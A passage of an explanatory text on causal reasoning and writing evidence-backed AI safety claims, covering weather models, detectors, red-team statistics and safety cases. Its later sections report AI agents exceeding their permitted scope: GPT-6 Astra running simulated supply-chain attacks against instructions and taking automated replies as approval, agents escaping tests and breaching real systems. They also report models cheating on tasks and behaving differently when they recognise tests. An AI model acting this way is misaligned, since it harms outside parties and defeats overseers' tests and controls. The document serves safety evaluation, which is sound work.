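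The 2025 theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, so it doesn't apply to a mechanism that changes after training. Both theorems also assume a fixed set of variables or states. More generally, Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between situations that its goals never test. Even a perfect model of the town before the discount chain opened might contain nothing about the chain.

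Researchers could instead look for the mechanism inside the network, but that evidence has similar limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from the network's internal values, they have found an association. If they change those values and the model starts to refuse, they have found an effect on the prompts they tested. Neither result shows that they have found the only mechanism behind refusal, or that this mechanism will work against a new kind of attack.

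### Weather models and storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest tests of learned models under unprecedented conditions, because researchers can remove the strongest events from the training data and then see how well the model predicts them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the training data.

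They trained five versions of the network on variations of the same historical weather data. One version had all the data from 1979 to 2015. Others left out tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three highest categories, either worldwide or in a single ocean region. They then tested the versions on forecasting Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All versions forecast global weather about equally well, so the usual score did not show the effect of leaving out strong storms. But the version trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Versions that lacked strong storms from only one region did better, and Sun and colleagues say the network shows promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another.

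Transport explains this contrast well. Storms obey the same physics in every ocean, and the Atlantic training data differed from the Pacific data only in its mix of storms, so a network can apply what it learns about strong Pacific storms to the Atlantic. If the training data has no strong storms from any ocean, the network has to extrapolate from weaker ones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same idea to Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, since an event that is new to one place may have happened elsewhere.

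A 2026 study by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues seemed to find similar problems in other models. They tested three learned models on local weather records broken after 2017 and compared them with a leading physics-based forecast. According to the summary in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the learned models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

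Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute this conclusion. The three models each produced a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C. The best average forecast is 40 °C. If we then examine only the days that reached 42 °C, every forecast was 2 degrees too low, although the forecaster did nothing wrong. Selecting more extreme days makes the apparent error larger. (Averaging doesn't explain the result for FourCastNet so easily, because Sun and colleagues compared versions of the same network.)

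A fairer test is whether a model gives a suitable probability to a record before anyone knows the outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran this test on four learned models that generate many possible forecasts, using land temperatures and wind speeds from 2022. They scored every forecast, including false alarms, and compared the models with the leading physics-based system of the same kind. The learned models did better on record heat and cold at almost every forecast length and margin beyond the previous record. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and in longer forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar result for heat.

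This is strong evidence against the claim that learned weather models generally fail beyond historical records, though it depends somewhat on which data the forecasts are scored against. The main comparison used a reconstruction of past weather that was also the learned models' main source of training data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the older single-forecast models, they found that scoring against a different reference dataset could reverse the ranking. The newer models kept most of their advantage on larger heat records when the reference changed.

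These results probably don't conflict with those of Sun and colleagues. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined a record separately for each place and calendar month. A temperature that sets a record for May could be ordinary for July, or for May a few hundred kilometres away, so the models may have trained on many similar days. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms anywhere in the world from the training data. A learned model can therefore outperform a physics-based model on a local record and still fail on an event unlike any in its training data.

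Recent results on cyclones don't settle that harder question. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that has issued live forecasts since June 2025 and predicts storm tracks more than a day further ahead than the best global models. Both studies are good evidence that learned models are useful for dangerous storms, but neither reports removing strong storms from the training data.

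*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) excluded 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of length and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training of a program called StormGen. The program then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm from that storm's initial rainfall, and many were longer and more intense than anything in training. This shows that a learned model can produce events beyond its training range, which helps engineers who need examples of possible floods. But the researchers also instructed the program to generate an extreme storm, so the result doesn't show that the program could have recognised from the first hours of rain that Harvey would be extreme.

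### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Unlike a weather model, a model that predicts deaths from a storm has the problem that forecasts may change the outcome it predicts. A forecast doesn't alter the storm's course, but early warnings can reduce loss of life, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note.

Suppose a city has never issued heat warnings, and a model trained on its records correctly predicts that next week's heatwave will cause 40 deaths if the city does nothing. The city opens cooled rooms and phones elderly residents, and 25 people die. Someone who compares the two numbers will conclude that the prediction was 60% too high, although it was accurate for the conditions it described.

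Retraining on the new records can make matters worse. If the records don't include the warnings, a model trained mostly on recent heatwaves will learn that a heatwave of this severity causes 25 deaths. If the city then decides the danger no longer justifies the expense and closes the cooled rooms, 40 people will die in the next heatwave that severe. The model must take the city's response as an input and predict deaths both with and without it. After several years of issuing warnings in every heatwave, the city will have no recent records without them, so overlap will fail too. If the city can't reach everyone at once, it could randomly choose which districts to phone first, which would at least measure the effect of earlier calls.

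A prediction can also make itself come true. Suppose a model predicts that the shop will sell 10 tubes of a new toothpaste each week, so the owner orders 10 a week. They sell out by Wednesday, and the model's error is zero, even though customers would have bought 30. Each week adds another sales record that seems to confirm the wrong estimate of demand.

Other people may deliberately respond to a new policy. In the original log, competitors' prices did not depend on the shop's price. Suppose the owner now uses a program that charges a high price whenever competitors are expensive, and expects good sales 70% of the time. If competitors notice the pattern and cut their prices as soon as the shop raises its own, they will be cheap whenever the shop is expensive, and the shop will get good sales only 20% of the time. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued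 in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The programs trained specifically to beat KataGo are an extreme case of deliberate response.

### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs can catch

Developers can add a check that flags inputs too different from the training data. The check might measure the distance to the nearest training example, or test whether several separately trained models disagree. When it flags an input, the system can fall back on a cautious action or ask a person to decide.

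A detector is most useful when overlap fails. If the old manager never charged a high price while competitors were cheap, a detector can mark any prediction for that combination as an extrapolation. It has to check combinations of values, because high prices and cheap competitors each appear in the data, just not together.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the route is used by forklifts, which never appeared in training. Delgrange proposes that a separate checking program should mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. The robot only needs to know that it has little experience of the route, not that forklifts use it. If forklifts started using the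 central corridor, the robot's long experience there would count in favour of certifying it even though it was no longer safe.

This kind of detector can miss most of the changes we have considered. In the second town, each day looks like some day in the original log, and only a count over many days would show that the mix has shifted. When customers start to shop online, their response to prices changes, but the recorded prices may look the same as before. The log has no column for the discount chain. A storm that later reaches Category 5 may look ordinary when the forecast begins because it is still weak.

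A prediction can also be right when the input is unfamiliar. AlphaZero can apply the rules of chess to positions that never came up in training, and the learned weather models did well on local heat records. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those but also 5% of the familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct, and staff may soon learn to ignore them.

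Comparing predictions with actual outcomes can reveal a changed mechanism even when the inputs look normal. The comparison takes time, however, and some harm may happen before anyone notices the change. It also works only for actions people still take. If the owner always charges the low price, his sales records can't show whether customers have begun to respond differently to the high one.

He can keep checking by charging the high price on one randomly chosen day in 20, which gives 15 trials over 300 days. About seven of them should have good sales if nothing has changed, but only one or two if online shopping has reduced the rate to 10%. Two or fewer good days would occur only about 1% of the time under the old rate, so a year of these trials would usually detect the change.

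## Writing a safety claim that the evidence supports

A shop owner can take a year to find out through trials that customers have changed, but AI developers usually have to commit themselves earlier, often to a claim such as "this system will not cause serious harm when deployed". That claim is a what-if prediction, because nobody has deployed the system yet and the evidence comes from tests in which the developers chose the inputs, the tools and the safeguards.

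Engineers call the argument behind a safety claim a safety case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context". If developers leave out the context, nobody can check the claim, because no observation would clearly contradict it.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose an online shop wants an AI assistant to answer its customers' messages. A usable claim about the assistant has eight parts.

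| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact version, with its instructions and filters | Version 3.2, message filter on |
| Permitted actions | What it can do, and what stops it from doing more | Read orders, write to customers, refund up to £50 |
| Environment | Who uses it and what it is connected to | The shop's customers; no internet access |
| Harm | An event that people can count | Sending one customer's personal details to another |
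| Time span | How long, and how many uses | 90 days, up to 10,000 conversations |
| Evidence | Which tests, how many, and the results | 520 test conversations, no leaks |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the tests to predict deployment | Customers will ask what they asked last year |
| Withdrawal | What would end the claim | A leak, or any change to the model or its tools |

"Serious harm" has to be defined as an event that two people would count the same way. The permitted actions need the most care, because a limit can be enforced in different ways. If the payment software rejects refunds above £50, the limit holds whatever the assistant writes. But if the limit is only in the assistant's instructions, it holds only as long as the assistant follows them, and predicting that it will requires evidence.

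### What 520 clean tests show

Suppose the 520 test conversations are independent and resemble those the assistant will have. If the assistant leaked details in a proportion p of such conversations, the chance of seeing no leak in the tests would be (1 − p)<sup>520</sup>. This is 5% when p is about 0.57%, so any higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. This rate is called the 95% upper limit, and dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same figure. At a rate of 0.57%, 10,000 conversations would produce 57 leaks on average.

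Now suppose 1% of customers will try to trick the assistant into revealing other people's details, and none of the tests covered this. If nothing is known about how it would respond, we have to allow for a leak every time, as with the missing outcomes in the shop's log:

0.99 × 0.57% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.57%

That is an average of up to 157 leaks. Running ten times as many ordinary tests without a leak would lower the limit only to 1.06%, because nearly all of it comes from the untested 1%. Testing some tricks would help more. The shop could also change its software so that the assistant can open only the records of the customer it is writing to.

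The amount of testing needed also depends on how long the model will be used. A developer would need about 58 million tests without a harmful event to be 95% confident that the chance of any harmful event in a million uses is at most 5%.

All these limits assume that the testers notice every leak. If they notice only half, the 0.57% becomes about 1.15%. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should read the record of what an agent did, not just check whether it completed the task. The failures they collected include agents refunding or charging customers more than double the right amount. They also list tests in which faulty tool use caused half or more of the failures, so a low score is poor evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

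### Red-team results as evidence

In red-team tests, people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]<sup>n</sup>

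where n is the number of independent tests. For 520 tests and a p of 0.1%, this is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a probability of 44%, which is hardly a change. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Higher rate, p | Chance that 520 tests are clean at this rate | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result | Clean tests needed for a 95% upper limit of p |
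|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 29,956 |

A few hundred tests can therefore provide substantial evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Kaur puts the practical ceiling at 100,000 tests, at which a clean result could not halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. That ceiling rests on an assumption about cost, so cheap automated tests would raise it.

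The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the release is unsafe, a clean result has to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. By Kaur's formula, this takes 915 tests when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Showing that a new version is safer than the old one also takes many tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, developers need about 3,700 tests of each version, although 299 clean tests are enough to show that one version's rate is below 1%.

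One of Kaur's comparisons is easy to misread. Kaur says that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result in 520 tests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. The ratio is correct, but both results are evidence for the lower of the two rates being compared. The higher rate predicts about five harms and the lower one between two and three, so even a single harm favours the lower rate.

The paper is a preprint from the research group at APIsec, a security company. Its arithmetic is correct and extends a rule that statisticians published in 1983. The harm rates are less certain because they are assumptions based on sparse published estimates.

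Kaur also examines what counts as one test. Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same prompt, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would count as roughly 153 independent tests, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. An attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one test. In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, testers found a problem with 4 of 328 prompts, but they had collected five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out what share of responses was harmful.

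Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a list of prompts, but only if they are good at telling unsafe systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, the same reduction as from about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers can estimate the team's success rate against unsafe systems by having it attack a known unsafe model, but Kaur found that they almost never report such a figure.

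The tests also have to resemble deployment. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The user messages contained ordinary conversations, so this comparison doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

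Checking for very rare harms would take more tests than anyone can run, so some researchers would rather prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which of the system's effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

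The earlier braking example shows what such a proof establishes. Suppose the world model states that a car's brakes respond within 0.4 seconds and then slow the car by at least 6.25 m/s². From 30 metres per second, the car stops within

30 × 0.4 + 30² / (2 × 6.25) = 84 metres

A verifier can therefore prove that a car never hits a stationary obstacle if its program starts to brake 84 metres before it. The proof covers every delay and deceleration within the stated range, including combinations that nobody has tested. But on a wet road where the car decelerates at 4 m/s², it would reach the obstacle at about 17 metres per second, even with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the brakes would be false on that road.

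Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if developers succeeded in building them. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A pricing program trained on a sales log |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | A network that generates driving videos |
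| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | A program that proposes many diagrams of a shop, including the experts' own |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully checked | An agreed diagram of the shop, with its equations |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A verified model of a motor |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A program that never outputs a price above £5 |

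Level 5 offers the most safety because it makes no assumptions about the world, but few important specifications can be stated without them. Software can guarantee that a price stays below £5, but whether the price harms anyone depends on the customers.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing provides some evidence. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test, and the 95% upper limit is about three per million miles. They add that even this conclusion would no longer hold if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars. Their main objection to testing is that testers may miss a fault that a cleverer attacker will find. Testers examined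 ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

### Can anyone model an open setting?

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. For example, the assistant's developers can describe the payment software exactly, but not everything a customer might write or do. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

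They first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. To model people, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and proving that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

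This makes the guarantee more realistic but can also make it useless. With an ε of 0.1%, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. The developers also need evidence for ε. If they compared the model with reality 520 times and found no errors, the upper limit on ε would be 0.57%, and the guarantee for 100 steps would be 56%. Allowing for a larger set of behaviours can also make the guarantee less useful. Extending the braking model to decelerations as low as 3 m/s² covers the wet road, but the car then has to start braking 162 metres before an obstacle. If the set includes drivers who might swerve into the car at any moment, perhaps no moving car is provably safe, and it is doubtful that even a parked one is.

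Their next reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the system needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee has to cover every way. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write a world model even if no proof follows. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and people may trust a "proof" more than its assumptions justify.

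Later work gives more reasons for caution. In the chess-like game described earlier, programs passed every test without containing a rule that often decided games between skilled players. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a system safe. A robot's model might predict almost everything correctly but lose track of an obstacle hidden from view, and the planner might then steer the robot into it. They add that testing a system with a world model gives more valuable results if the model is independent of that system and its simulated conditions cover those of actual use.

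Proof is most useful for the closed parts of a system. A developer can prove that the payment software never approves a refund above £50, because its code determines which refunds it approves. A claim about what customers will do with the assistant's advice still has to rely on tests and stated assumptions.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release to find out whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the method. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the environment's responses. Most scenarios began with a summary of work that the tested model had supposedly done, so that AISI could simulate the later stages of a long task without simulating the earlier ones. If the tested model detected a mistake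 in the simulation, the other model could go back and correct it.

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The tests involved no real systems and ran with the filters that normally block such activity turned off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

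These results contradict any claim that Astra always stays within its instructions. They are also reasonable evidence that Astra is more likely than Sol to attack in scenarios of this kind. But 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers would see such an attack, because the scenarios resembled earlier incidents and customers use the model with its filters on.

The test also exposed a weakness in a common safeguard, which is to have the system ask for permission before it acts. Astra often asked before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A safety claim that relies on this safeguard therefore has to state who answers and what happens if nobody does.

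OpenAI, by contrast, described Astra as better aligned than Sol. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This finding and AISI's may both be correct, because they concern different tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol misbehaves in 0.2% of ordinary tasks and Astra in 0.1%, that AISI's figures apply to security tasks, and that every kind of misbehaviour counts equally.

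| Share of security tasks | Sol misbehaves overall | Astra misbehaves overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.26% | 0.39% |

Astra does better overall with the first mix of tasks and worse with the second, so calling it "better aligned" without specifying the tasks is an incomplete claim.

Some specific kinds of misbehaviour fell almost to zero in Astra, but this did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate one of the incidents below. Transformer quotes his suspicion that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives". The figures can't show whether he is right. As KataGo's losses to new attackers showed, an improvement on known failures needs to be tested on failures the developers haven't seen.

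### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its security tests. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error had left a test environment, run by another company, connected to the internet. The stated environment (see the table of parts) was therefore wrong. The testers were unknowingly running a deployment, and the tests caused the harm they were meant to predict.

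In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Here the isolation failed because of what the agents did. The claim "the test environment is isolated" is therefore a prediction about what a particular model can do, and developers need new evidence for it whenever they test a more capable model.

AISI had its own incident later that month. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations, across 122 attempts at two security challenges. AISI knows of no resulting harm. OpenAI attributes two of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and states that the instructions had named the systems in scope. The agents could reach the internet, so keeping them within that scope depended on the instructions. A single attempt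 can include several unsanctioned actions, so these figures don't mean that 16% of attempts went wrong.

A mistake in the environment can also make a model look more capable than the test shows. Late in 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But a setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore supports a claim about an attacker who already has some access to the network. AISI plans to test both starting points separately.

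Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower limit of 78% for the success rate on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs used the same one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: the models' safeguards were disabled, nobody was defending the network, and it was smaller and tidier than most real ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the result seriously but cautioned that it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

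Success in the intended environment can still be misleading, because the model may have cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it. Asking the models did not reliably reveal this, so someone needs to check how a model succeeded before making a claim about its ability.

### When the model recognises the test

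A prediction based on tests assumes that the system will behave the same way in deployment. A model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Testing with the same inputs that customers will send doesn't fix this if something else reveals the test.

Suppose a model recognises up to 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. As few as 104 of 520 clean tests then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and the upper limit for its harm rate in deployment rises from 0.57% to 2.8%. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit. Running more tests would not help, because a single policy of behaving well in recognised tests could produce any number of clean results.

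Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that identifies its targets as simulated might attack them because doing so would hurt nobody. AISI names this recognition as the main limitation of its results for Astra. The 29.2% could therefore overstate or understate what Astra would do with real targets in the same situations.

The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a simulation, is more dangerous because the model may do there what it would do in a test. In the most serious case in AISI's July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people. AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines what the model said about its situation, how those statements related to its choice, and whether they were reasonable given the information it had. AISI also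 built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such behaviour is. AISI can use them to estimate how often a model attacks in a simulation, but it is again uncertain how far the model recognises that the scenarios are simulated.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by using unedited customer messages. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the logs of a small, closely monitored release. If the model behaves equally well in both, that is some evidence against the problem, at least for harms common enough to appear in the logs.

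### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network, so it might reveal whether a model recognises a test and whether this affects its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should match each interpretability claim to one of the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. The next table applies their standard to test recognition.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
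|---|---|---|
| A classifier can tell from the model's internal values whether it is in a test | Those values contain information about being tested | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing those values makes the model misbehave more often on a set of prompts | The change has this effect on those prompts | Whether other parts of the model also recognise tests, and what happens on other prompts |
| In one recorded run, the same change would have led to misbehaviour | The effect of the change in that run | Whether the result holds for any other run |

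As with refusals, none of this evidence rules out other mechanisms, so it can't support the claim "we have removed the model's ability to recognise tests". Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. A magnet would reveal the difference. Similarly, a network may contain something that none of the researchers' tools can detect.

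Plain-language descriptions can be especially misleading. Researchers often have a language model describe when part of a network is active, then test whether the description predicts its activity on new text. A label such as "suspects a test" could predict that activity even if this part had no influence on behaviour, and random structure can also score highly under such methods. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state what quantity they measured, what changes they made to the network, and which other explanations still fit the results. A safety case can then use an interpretability result as evidence about particular prompts and changes.

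### An overbroad claim, rewritten

Suppose the online shop's developers have written, "Our assistant has passed extensive safety testing and will not cause serious harm to customers." The version below contains all eight parts. An owner who reads it may well restrict the assistant's access to customer records before launch, which the original sentence gives him no reason to do.

> This claim covers version 3.2 of the assistant, with its current instructions and message filter. The assistant can read the shop's orders, write to customers and make refunds, but the payment software rejects any refund above £50. It has no access to the internet. It will answer messages from the shop's customers for 90 days, in up to 10,000 conversations. With 95% confidence, it will send one customer's personal details to another in no more than 1.57% of conversations, an average of up to 157 leaks. The claim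 covers no other harm. Testers ran 520 conversations based on unedited messages from last year, chosen at random and each from a different customer. Two reviewers read the full logs and found no leaks, which gives an upper limit of 0.57% for ordinary conversations. Nobody has tested deliberate attempts to obtain other people's details, so the 1.57% limit assumes that such attempts make up no more than 1% of conversations and that all of them succeed. The claim also assumes that other customers will write the kinds of messages they wrote last year, that the reviewers would have noticed any leak, and that the assistant did not behave better because it recognised the tests. The shop will switch off the assistant and withdraw this claim if staff confirm a leak, if deliberate attempts exceed 1% of conversations, or if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its filter or its tools. Otherwise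 the claim expires after 90 days or 10,000 conversations, whichever comes first.
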